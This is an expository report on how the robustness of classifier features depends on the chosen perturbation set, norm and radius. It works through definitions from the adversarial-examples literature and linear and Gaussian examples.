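# Whether a feature's robustness depends on the threat model

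## Features, perturbation sets and the question of relativity

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It relies on properties of the input that correlated with the class in its training data. Researchers call these properties features, and they call a feature robust if it still predicts the class after an adversary has altered the input within stated limits. Whether a feature counts as robust can therefore depend on the limits a researcher chooses.

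The idea grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations chosen to make a classifier fail. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda. They moved each pixel value by 0.007 in whichever direction increased the network's error. This is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on the scale used by GoogLeNet, the network under attack. GoogLeNet then classified the picture as a gibbon, although the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the change as unnoticeable.

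### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to the data, whereas many early explanations treated them as quirks of the network. They argued that a network learns any pattern that helps it classify, and that some patterns that remain predictive on new images are faint enough for an adversary to change.

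To make this exact, they took the case of two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and defined a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers. A function that scores how furry an animal looks would qualify, and so would one that no person could put into words. They scaled every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so that multiplying a feature by ten does not make it look ten times as informative. A feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

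$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho .$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so its average measures how strongly the two are correlated. With this scaling the average cannot exceed 1.

For robustness, an adversary enters the formula. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the perturbation set, the set of alterations $\delta$ that the adversary may apply to input $x$. A useful feature is robust if, for some $\gamma > 0$,

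$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma .$$

For each image, the adversary picks the change in $\Delta(x)$ that pulls the feature furthest from the label, and robust usefulness is the feature's average agreement with the label after these changes. If a feature has a usefulness of 0.6 and the adversary can push its value by 0.4 in the harmful direction on every image, its robust usefulness is 0.2, and it is robust. Under a different perturbation set that allows a push of 0.9, the same feature on the same images has a robust usefulness of −0.3, which means that on average it points towards the wrong class.

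Ilyas and colleagues use the term "useful, non-robust feature" only for this last case, in which the correlation turns negative. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, apply it to any useful feature that fails the robustness test, including one whose correlation only falls to zero. This report uses the broader definition from here on because it is more convenient.

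The formal definition is also looser than the intuition behind it. Ilyas and colleagues concede that one could build a "useful, non-robust" feature by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, a point they credit to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). They argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures as an explanation, because a network that had learned only from the mixtures would not have generalised.

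The formula does not specify what $\Delta$ should contain, and researchers have chosen different sets. Springer and colleagues use a Euclidean ball of radius ε. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a small bound and gives 4/255 as a common value for images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) defines robustness to a particular corruption, such as fog or blur, rather than to an adversary. Its definition also omits the label and measures only how far the corruption distorts the feature.

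Other descriptions make robustness sound like a property of the feature alone. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes robust features as high-signal directions that encode stable patterns, and non-robust features as faint and high-frequency. The paper's test of this description still requires a perturbation set, and it uses a Euclidean one.

The interesting perturbation sets lie between two extremes, which show how much a feature's robustness depends on the choice of $\Delta(x)$. If $\Delta(x)$ allows no change to the image, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness and every useful feature is robust. If it allows the adversary to replace the image with any other, no feature is robust, because a feature with mean zero and variance one takes both positive and negative values, and the adversary can always find an input that gives it the wrong sign.

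### Norms, radii and threat models

Most work on images builds $\Delta(x)$ from a norm, which measures the size of an alteration, and a radius ε, the largest size allowed. The resulting set is a ball around the image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th pixel value. Setting $p = 1$ gives the sum of the absolute changes and $p = 2$ gives Euclidean length. As $p$ grows without limit, only the largest single change counts, and this is the ℓ∞ norm.

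Under an ℓ∞ constraint, an adversary can change every pixel at once, each by up to a fixed amount. The result is typically a faint pattern over the whole picture, as with the panda. Goodfellow and colleagues chose this constraint because cameras and file formats discard differences below their own precision, so a classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. This argument covers only very small changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed changes of a quarter of the full brightness range, arguing instead that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits easily.

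An ℓ2 threat model limits the sum of the squared pixel changes across the whole image, so a large change to one pixel uses more of the adversary's budget than the same total change spread over many pixels. An ℓ1 threat model limits the sum of the absolute changes, so concentrating the change uses no more of the budget than spreading it, and the adversary can black out a handful of pixels completely.

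Which of two changes to an image is larger can depend on the norm. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving one of these numbers from one end to the other is a change of size 1 in all three norms. Moving every number by one grey level, 1/255, is a change of about 12 in ℓ1, 0.22 in ℓ2 and 0.004 in ℓ∞. The second change is therefore about twelve times as large as the first in ℓ1, but only 1/255 as large in ℓ∞.

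Carlini and Wagner declined to say which norm was best, and noted that none perfectly matches human judgements of how similar two images look. Later work has tried to match those judgements more closely with perceptual distances, which usually come from a neural network.

A threat model consists of a way to measure the size of alterations and a maximum allowed size, the radius ε. In computer security the term also covers what the attacker knows (Carlini and Wagner assume complete access to the network), but only the measure and the radius matter for a feature's robustness. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, counts both as "part of the robustness specification". Classifier tests often leave the radius open. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting robust accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed alteration, against increasing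 ε. This avoids choosing a single arbitrary radius, but each curve still applies to only one norm.

The perturbation set also enters into how people train robust networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce its average error, or loss $L$, on the training data. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst allowed version of each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\,\right].$$

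Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that raise the loss and moves the image back inside the ball whenever a step leaves it. Goodfellow and colleagues used a cruder early version that took a single step and gave altered and unaltered images equal weight. It cut the error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, while adversarial training discourages reliance on features that $\Delta$ makes non-robust. A different $\Delta$ may therefore leave the network with different features.

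### The robust and non-robust datasets

Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial training to separate the two kinds of feature in real images. They limited the adversary to perturbations within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reduced to nine broad animal classes.

To build a robust dataset, they first trained a network adversarially. For each training image, they then took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the new image the original's label. The starting picture was unrelated to that label, so only the features the robust network uses should connect the new image to it. They then trained a fresh network on these images with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 85.4% on normal CIFAR-10 test images, 48.2% under attack at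 radius 0.25 and 21.9% at radius 0.5. A network with ordinary training on the original images scored 95.3%, 4.5% and zero. The adversarially trained network scored 70.9% at radius 0.5, so filtering the data gave a good part of the protection, but far from all of it.

In the second construction, the researchers altered each image, within the same ℓ2 radius, until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, but networks trained on this dataset classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Some of that accuracy might come from robust features that the alteration had shifted slightly towards the new label. To control for this, Ilyas and colleagues also made a version in which a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so that robust features consistently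 pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 43.7%, still well above chance, so the small alterations must have carried information about the classes.

Researchers dispute how far this explains adversarial examples in general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some of them exploit blind spots in one network's weights and involve no data feature, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. A network's failure under attack therefore doesn't prove that it relied on a non-robust feature. *Natural Jammers* (2026) notes that features are useful only on average. It identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features misleading the standard networks.

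Both datasets depend on the choice of an ℓ2 ball. The "robust" dataset holds the features that a network uses after training against ℓ2 attacks of a certain size, and the relabelled dataset holds whatever an ℓ2 alteration of that size can plant in an image. Neither result shows whether the same features would be classed as robust or non-robust under an ℓ∞ budget or a rotation.

### Robustness as a relation

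The dependence on a set of changes is not peculiar to adversarial examples. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, analyse the word "robust" as machine learning researchers use it in general. In everyday speech it applies to one thing at a time, such as a coffee machine that rarely breaks down, and leaves open what the thing has to withstand. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a usable concept needs four parts. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that one considers, and the tolerance is how much the target may move before one stops calling it robust. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

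$$d_T\big(T,\; T|_{do(M=m)}\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M ,$$

where $D_M$ is the domain, $\alpha_T$ the tolerance, $d_T$ a measure of how far the target has moved, and $do(M=m)$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$.

They hold that the domain must have limits. If no change to the modifier could affect the target, the modifier is not a cause of the target, and the target's robustness to it is trivial. The right tolerance depends on the stakes, and is lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

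Freiesleben and Grote mostly discuss whole models, but their scheme also fits a single feature well. The target is the feature's correlation with the label, and the modifier is the input. The domain is every way an adversary could pick one alteration from $\Delta(x)$ for each image. The tolerance is the feature's initial usefulness minus the $\gamma$ it has to keep. Only losses should count against it, since an alteration that strengthens the correlation does no harm. Trivial robustness can't arise, because a feature that no change to the input could affect would be constant and so predict nothing.

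The standard definition takes the worst case over all of $\Delta$ but accepts any positive $\gamma$, so a feature that falls from 0.9 to 0.01 still counts as robust. Two researchers with the same threat model could therefore disagree about a feature because they require different values of $\gamma$. Holding $\gamma$ fixed keeps this issue separate from the choice of $\Delta$.

### Two questions behind the trivial one

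Robustness is defined relative to a set of perturbations $\Delta$, so a claim about whether a feature is robust is incomplete unless it specifies $\Delta$. But the choice of $\Delta$ might make little difference in practice. The melting point of ice also depends on pressure, but it hardly changes over the pressures people live at, so they can leave the pressure out. Whether the same is true of $\Delta$ depends on two further questions that we can't answer from the definition.

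One question is whether the same feature, on the same data, can be robust under one reasonable perturbation set and non-robust under another. A reasonable set must not let the adversary change what the picture shows, because the robustness formula keeps the original label $y$. If a perturbation turned a cat into a dog, a feature that correctly followed the change would count as non-robust. The comparison must also use the same feature under each set. The usual experiment instead compares networks trained against different adversaries, and those networks may have learned different features.

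Enlarging a perturbation set cannot raise a feature's robust usefulness, so a feature that is robust at a small radius may not be robust at a larger one, but a feature that fails at the small radius also fails at the larger one. For one feature to be robust only under the first of two sets and another only under the second, neither set can contain the other. Balls in different norms often meet this condition. For a linear feature, the exact drop in usefulness is the radius times the dual norm of the feature's weights.

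The other question is whether anything besides a researcher's choice makes one perturbation set privileged. Current practice gives little sign that anything does. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) holds that the distance measure should fit the threat, but finds that researchers have set the allowed perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) likewise says that the radius ε is often chosen arbitrarily, and usually justified by looking at the altered images. Both propose setting the radius by how much accuracy a model loses. This makes comparisons fairer, but the perturbation set then depends on the model under test, so whether a feature counts as robust would also depend on the model.

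Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle under a "human-selected notion of similarity". That selection can still have good grounds, and candidates include human perception, the meaning of the image and the structure of the data. If one of these justifies a particular perturbation set, disagreement among the other sets would not make robustness relative in any deep sense, because they would be poor approximations to the right one. If none does, a feature that is robust under all reasonable sets could still be called robust without qualification, but claims about the robustness of other features would have to name the threat model.

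## How the choice of norm decides which features are robust

Linear features are the easiest case for checking whether the same feature can be robust under one reasonable perturbation set and non-robust under another, because the effect of the worst perturbation has an exact formula. A linear feature is a weighted sum $f(x) = w \cdot x$ of the input's coordinates, such as the pixel values of an image, with fixed weights $w$. Its robustness under a given norm depends on how the weights are spread across the coordinates.

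### Concentrated and spread-out weights

When an adversary adds $\delta$ to the input, a linear feature changes by $w \cdot \delta$, whatever the input was. The adversary wants to make this change as large as possible in the harmful direction. Hölder's inequality limits it:

$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p , \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1 .$$

The ℓq norm is dual to the ℓp norm, so an alteration of ℓp size ε can shift the feature by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

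*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) gives alterations that reach this limit. An ℓ∞ adversary moves every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, which shifts the feature by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the panda picture in the same way, treating the network as linear near the image. An ℓ1 adversary puts its whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, where each unit has the most effect, and shifts the feature by ε times that absolute weight. An ℓ2 adversary changes each coordinate in proportion to its weight and shifts the feature by ε times the Euclidean length of $w$.

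Putting the worst shift into the definition of robust usefulness gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} y\, w \cdot (x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y\, w \cdot x\,] - \varepsilon \|w\|_q .$$

Only the last term depends on the norm. Consider two features on inputs with 10,000 coordinates, both with weights of Euclidean length 1. The first puts all its weight on a single coordinate, so an adversary can shift it by ε under ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1. The second gives every coordinate a weight of 0.01, so an adversary can shift it by 100ε under ℓ∞, ε under ℓ2 and 0.01ε under ℓ1. Spreading the weights out makes a feature easier to attack under ℓ∞ and harder under ℓ1, and makes no difference under ℓ2.

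A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, which amounts to an ℓ1 budget. Earlier researchers had advised designers of spam filters to spread the weights evenly, on heuristic grounds. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, justified this advice with the dual norm. They trained several linear filters on the 200 words most informative about spam, each with a different penalty on the weights, then simulated a spammer who adds or removes words. The filter trained to keep its largest weight small, which tends to even the weights out, withstood this attack best. The same penalty worked best for detecting malicious PDF files, where the attacker inserts extra keywords.

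### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised an artificial classification task in which a classifier can rely on a concentrated feature or a spread-out one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, later used it to compare norms. The concentrated feature is a single strong coordinate, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with a probability of, say, 95% and has the opposite sign otherwise. The spread-out feature consists of $d$ weak coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean equal to a small number η times the label.

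With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03 but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An adversary can make the strong coordinate uninformative by moving it from ±1 to 0. This changes one number by 1, so the perturbation has size 1 in every norm. The adversary can make the average uninformative by moving each weak coordinate by 0.03 towards the wrong class. That perturbation has size 0.03 in ℓ∞, $0.03 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 3$ in ℓ2, and $0.03 \times 10{,}000 = 300$ in ℓ1, and no smaller perturbation has the same effect in any of these norms.

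The table shows how useful each feature remains under different adversaries. Both features are scaled to variance one on unaltered data. One value is very large because an attack can push a scaled feature far outside its usual range.

| Adversary | Strong coordinate | Average of the weak coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.5 | 0.40 | −14.9 |
| ℓ2, radius 1.5 | −0.60 | 0.47 |
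| ℓ1, radius 2 | −1.10 | 0.94 |

Only the strong coordinate is robust under the ℓ∞ adversary, and only the average is robust under the ℓ2 and ℓ1 adversaries, even though the features and the data are the same. Tramèr and Boneh start their analysis from this reversal and prove that no single classifier for this task can withstand both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

The reversal can also occur between norms closer together than ℓ1 and ℓ∞. In a general ℓp norm, neutralising the average takes a perturbation of size $0.03 \times 10{,}000^{1/p}$, which equals 1 when $p$ is about 2.6. The strong coordinate takes a smaller perturbation to neutralise than the average when $p$ is below this threshold, and a larger one when $p$ is above it. If the number of weak coordinates grows while η shrinks as $3/\sqrt{d}$, so that the average stays equally accurate, the threshold moves towards $p = 2$.

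The disagreement in the table remains when the radii are made comparable. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) defines an attack as "genuinely small" if its radius is much smaller than the average norm of an input, measured in the adversary's own norm. In the task above, an input has an average norm of about 4 in ℓ∞, 100 in ℓ2 and 8,000 in ℓ1. Setting each radius to 1.5% of these values gives 0.06, 1.5 and 120. At the ℓ∞ radius, the usefulness of the average falls from 0.95 to −0.95, because the attack makes every weak coordinate look exactly as if it came from the other class, while the strong coordinate keeps a usefulness of 0.84. At the ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii, the average keeps a usefulness of 0.47 and 0.57 respectively, while that of the strong coordinate is strongly negative.

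Whether a feature is robust also depends on what counts as a single feature, because a robust feature can consist entirely of non-robust ones. A change of size 0.03 in any norm is enough to make a single weak coordinate useless. But the average of the weak coordinates stays useful under an ℓ2 attack fifty times as large, because the adversary has to alter thousands of coordinates while keeping the total change within the ℓ2 limit.

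### The best classifier under each norm

These two features were hand-picked, and a better classifier might avoid the problem by combining coordinates differently. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve against an adversary when the data are normally distributed. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates the result more simply. In the case where the two classes are equally common and have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the adversary does best by moving all inputs in each class the same distance and direction towards the other class, so that the classes overlap as much as possible. The class means become $\mu - z$ and $-(\mu - z)$, where $z$ is the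 point within the adversary's budget that lies closest to $\mu$. The best robust classifier is linear, with weights $\mu - z$, and its error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\|\mu - z\|_2$.

The norm determines $z$, and through it which coordinates the best classifier uses:

- Under ℓ∞, the adversary subtracts up to ε from the size of every coordinate's mean. A coordinate whose mean is smaller than ε gets a weight of zero.
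- Under ℓ1, the adversary spends the budget on the largest means and cuts them down to a common level. The smaller ones keep their full weight.
- Under ℓ2, all the means shrink by the same factor, so the same classifier is best at every radius.

Bhagoji and colleagues attribute non-robust features to a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the geometry of the data. In this setting, the data's noise is equally strong in all directions, so ℓ2 matches the data and the other two norms do not.

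Dan and colleagues give an extreme example of this mismatch, in which even the best possible classifier is nearly perfect under one norm and no better than guessing under another. They compare two tasks whose class means have the same Euclidean length, 6. In the first task the mean is spread evenly over all $d$ coordinates, and in the second it lies entirely in one. Without an adversary, both have a minimum error of about one in a billion. An ℓ∞ adversary that can change each coordinate by $6/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.06 for 10,000 coordinates, can make the two classes in the first task identical. In the second task it can only reduce the mean from 6 to 5.94, and the minimum error stays at roughly one in a billion. An ℓ1 adversary with a budget of 6 has the opposite effect, removing the concentrated mean entirely but reducing the length of the spread-out one only to 5.94.

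Dohmatob and Scetbon show that even the rule that generated the labels can be fragile. They study regression, where the label is a number, and measure failure by the squared error. In their example the label is a weighted sum of d independent normal coordinates, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, plus a little noise. The squares of these weights add up to less than 1.65 for any d, but the sum of the weights themselves grows like $\log d$. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius about $1/\log d$ can therefore always cause a sizeable error, even though that radius shrinks as d grows.

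With 10,000 coordinates and no noise, the radius is about 0.11 and the true rule's worst-case squared error averages about 1.1. Keeping only the first 20 weights and setting the rest to zero reduces this to about 0.34. Under ℓ2, the same truncation increases the worst-case error at every radius up to about 9, because it loses accuracy and only reduces the Euclidean length of the weights from 1.28 to 1.26.

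However, calling the true rule fragile is a problem if the label is a weighted sum of the coordinates, because changing the coordinates then changes the correct answer, which a reasonable perturbation set must not allow. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues avoids this problem because the label is chosen first and the coordinates depend on it.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, deal with the problem by counting only "consistent" attacks, which change the model's output but leave the true score as it was. For a true rule with weights $w_\star$ and a model with weights $\hat{w}$, an ordinary attack on the input $x$ succeeds when $\varepsilon\|\hat{w}\|_q \ge |\hat{w} \cdot x|$. A consistent attack exists when

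$$\varepsilon \,\min_{\nu} \|\hat{w} - \nu w_\star\|_q \;\ge\; |\hat{w} \cdot x| .$$

The left side now measures only the part of the model that differs from the true rule. It is zero if the model is the true rule, so by this standard Dohmatob and Scetbon's rule is not fragile at all. For every other model the condition still contains the dual norm, so the choice of norm still matters even after excluding alterations that change the answer.

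A change in a model's design can also improve robustness under one norm and reduce it under another. Ribeiro and Schön simulated linear regression with more and more input coordinates and a fixed number of training examples. Once the model had more weights than examples, adding coordinates lowered its error on unaltered data and under ℓ2 attack, but raised its error under ℓ∞ attack. They explain that as the model spreads its weights over more coordinates, the weights' Euclidean length falls, but the sum of their absolute values does not.

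### A non-linear case

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, look for a similar conflict where the boundary between the classes has to be curved. In their example, the classes are two concentric spheres. A classifier must separate them, and the further its boundary lies from both spheres, the larger the alterations it can withstand.

With two concentric spheres, the best boundary under ℓ2 is a third sphere halfway between them. Under ℓ∞, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell take the boundary to be the set of points equally far from both spheres in that norm. To find a point on it, they place a cube with one face touching the inner sphere at its pole and enlarge the cube until its corners reach the outer sphere. The cube's centre is then on the boundary. A cube's corners are $\sqrt{d}$ times as far from its centre as its faces are, so in high dimensions they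 reach the outer sphere while the cube is still tiny, and the centre is very close to the inner sphere. With radii of 1 and 3 in 10,000 dimensions, the ℓ2 boundary is a distance of 1 from each class, whereas the ℓ∞ boundary comes within 0.03 of the inner sphere at the pole. An ℓ2 adversary starting at the pole needs only a very small change to cross the ℓ∞ boundary.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, but their two-sphere example shows only that a boundary designed for ℓ∞ can be poor under ℓ2. Where all coordinates are equal, the spheres are only 0.02 apart in ℓ∞, so no boundary can guarantee robustness beyond an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01. The sphere halfway between them guarantees that much everywhere, so it is optimal under both norms by the paper's worst-case measure. The evidence that each norm can favour a different feature comes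 from the linear examples.

### Equivalent norms and reversed rankings

A mathematician might object that all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant times any other. If so, a feature that is robust in one norm ought to be robust in all of them. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the constants for the three common norms:

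$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The objection is correct that the choice of norm doesn't decide whether a useful linear feature is robust at some radius above zero. In every norm, such a feature is robust until ε reaches its usefulness divided by the dual norm of its weights. But the constants relating the norms can grow with the dimension $d$. Between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ the constant is $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values. A classifier that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5, the radius that Ilyas and colleagues used, must therefore also withstand ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.5/55, or slightly more than 2/255. In the other direction, robustness at the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 radius of about 0.03.

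No single conversion factor between the norms' radii corrects for this, because the right factor differs between features. For the average of the weak coordinates, an ℓ2 radius has to be 100 times the ℓ∞ radius to do the same damage, whereas for the strong coordinate the two radii are equal. At any ℓ∞ radius between 0.03 and 0.9, the strong coordinate is robust and the average is not. No ℓ2 radius makes only the strong coordinate robust. Both features are robust below 0.9, only the average is robust between 0.9 and 3, and neither is robust above 3. Vilucchio and colleagues adjust the radius for each norm as the dimension grows, so that attacks neither become harmless nor always succeed. In their calculations, ℓ2 attacks still caused more errors than ℓ∞ attacks.

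The same reasoning explains why the norm can seem unimportant for a single linear classifier. Göpfert and colleagues call a plot of error rate against attack radius a robustness curve. The distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_q$, where $b$ is a constant offset. Changing the norm changes only the denominator, which is the same for every input, so it stretches or compresses the curve without changing its shape.

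When the norm changes, however, the error curves of two classifiers generally stretch by different factors. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has an error rate of 5% up to a radius of 1 and fails completely beyond it, in all three norms. One that uses the average reaches an error rate of 50% at a radius of 0.03 in ℓ∞ and at 3 in ℓ2. The average is the better classifier at every radius under ℓ2, but under ℓ∞ it is better only up to a radius of about 0.014, and from there to 1 the strong coordinate is far better. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) point out in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that the curves of linear classifiers in general can cross in one norm and not in another, as they do here.

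For non-linear classifiers, the norm can also change the shape of the curve. Göpfert and colleagues place a set of points at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabolic decision boundary. The ℓ2 curve jumps from no errors to all errors at a radius of 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise in several steps because distances to the parabola in those norms vary from point to point.

Risse and colleagues also found that the ranking of two trained networks reversed when the norm changed. Both were small CIFAR-10 networks trained to keep the boundary far from the training images. The first was trained with that distance measured in ℓ2 and with adversarial training, and the second with the distance measured in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The first was more robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and the second at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. These results are estimates from attacks, which can miss some successful alterations. The choice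 of radius may also explain part of the reversal, since the networks' robustness curves looked broadly similar in the two norms and crossed several times in each.

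## How the choice of radius changes the verdict

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the radius ε as well as the norm. The task with one strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones shows this with the norm fixed at ℓ2. The table gives each feature's robust usefulness at three radii and, in brackets, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that feature.

| ℓ2 radius | Strong coordinate | Average of the weak coordinates |
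|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 (95%) | 0.79 (99%) |
| 1.5 | −0.60 (0%) | 0.47 (93%) |
| 3.5 | −2.60 (0%) | −0.16 (31%) |

Both features are robust at a radius of 0.5, only the average is robust at 1.5, and neither is robust at 3.5, because each feature stops being robust at a different radius.

One could therefore report the threshold instead of choosing a radius. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure a classifier by the average ℓ2 size of the smallest change that flips its output. In their example, each image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, and every pixel is also very slightly brighter in the first class and darker in the second. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels classifies every image correctly, but in a four-pixel version a change of size 0.1 flips its output. A quadratic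 classifier that detects the line's direction is just as accurate, and flipping its output takes a change that visibly alters the line. Fawzi and colleagues say that the second classifier has learned a stronger concept. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, also avoids a preset radius, on the grounds that other benchmarks set theirs arbitrarily.

A threshold is still large or small only relative to the changes that matter in some application. Most experiments fix a radius, and their conclusions can depend on it. For example, doubling the ℓ2 radius from 0.25 to 0.5 more than halved the robust accuracy of the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on their "robust" dataset. In a 2019 online discussion of the paper, Andrew Ilyas warned against using the results at 0.25 to judge whether robust features matter more than non-robust ones, because robust networks do much worse against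 larger changes that people still cannot notice.

### How researchers set the radius

Many researchers take their radii from earlier work. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark that ranks networks by robust accuracy, uses values from the literature that are meant to leave the true label unchanged everywhere in the ball. Radii differ widely between datasets, with the largest in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) about 77 times the smallest. That paper follows recent practice in using ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

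Other papers set the radius by how well networks withstand attacks of that size. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) compares attacks as different as ℓ1 changes and artificial fog, testing each at six sizes calibrated by the accuracy that adversarial training can reach against it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) chooses ℓ1 budgets separately for each robust network to avoid attack success rates near 0% or 100%. Because the budgets differ, the paper interprets the results only within each network.

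Researchers use such procedures because geometry alone doesn't determine which radius in one norm is equivalent to a given radius in another. On CIFAR-10, the two usual settings are an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls the ℓ2 setting the weaker threat. The 20 networks that RobustBench lists for the ℓ2 setting have a mean robust accuracy of 76.36%, compared with 53.44% for the 98 listed for ℓ∞.

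But which threat is weaker depends on the feature. At these radii, the ℓ∞ adversary can shift an evenly weighted linear feature about 3.5 times as far as the ℓ2 adversary can. If the feature uses only a single input value, the ℓ2 adversary can shift it 16 times as far as the ℓ∞ adversary can. The RobustBench averages therefore partly reflect which features those networks use.

### When the ball contains another class

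The true labels set an upper limit on the radius. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the oracle, the source of true labels, which for images is usually human judgement. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the smallest change that gives an image $x$ with label $y$ a different true class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\},$$

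where $\bot$ stands for images that show no class at all. Once ε reaches $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier can only be robust at $x$ if it gives the same answer to two images with different true classes. It has to ignore whatever distinguishes them.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the true class changes while the model's output does not. A classifier that always gives the same answer is robust at every radius but completely open to this attack. A more realistic example is an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It withstands most ℓ∞ changes of almost 0.5, because most pixels start close to 0 or 1. But some pairs of images that look like different digits to a person become identical after rounding.

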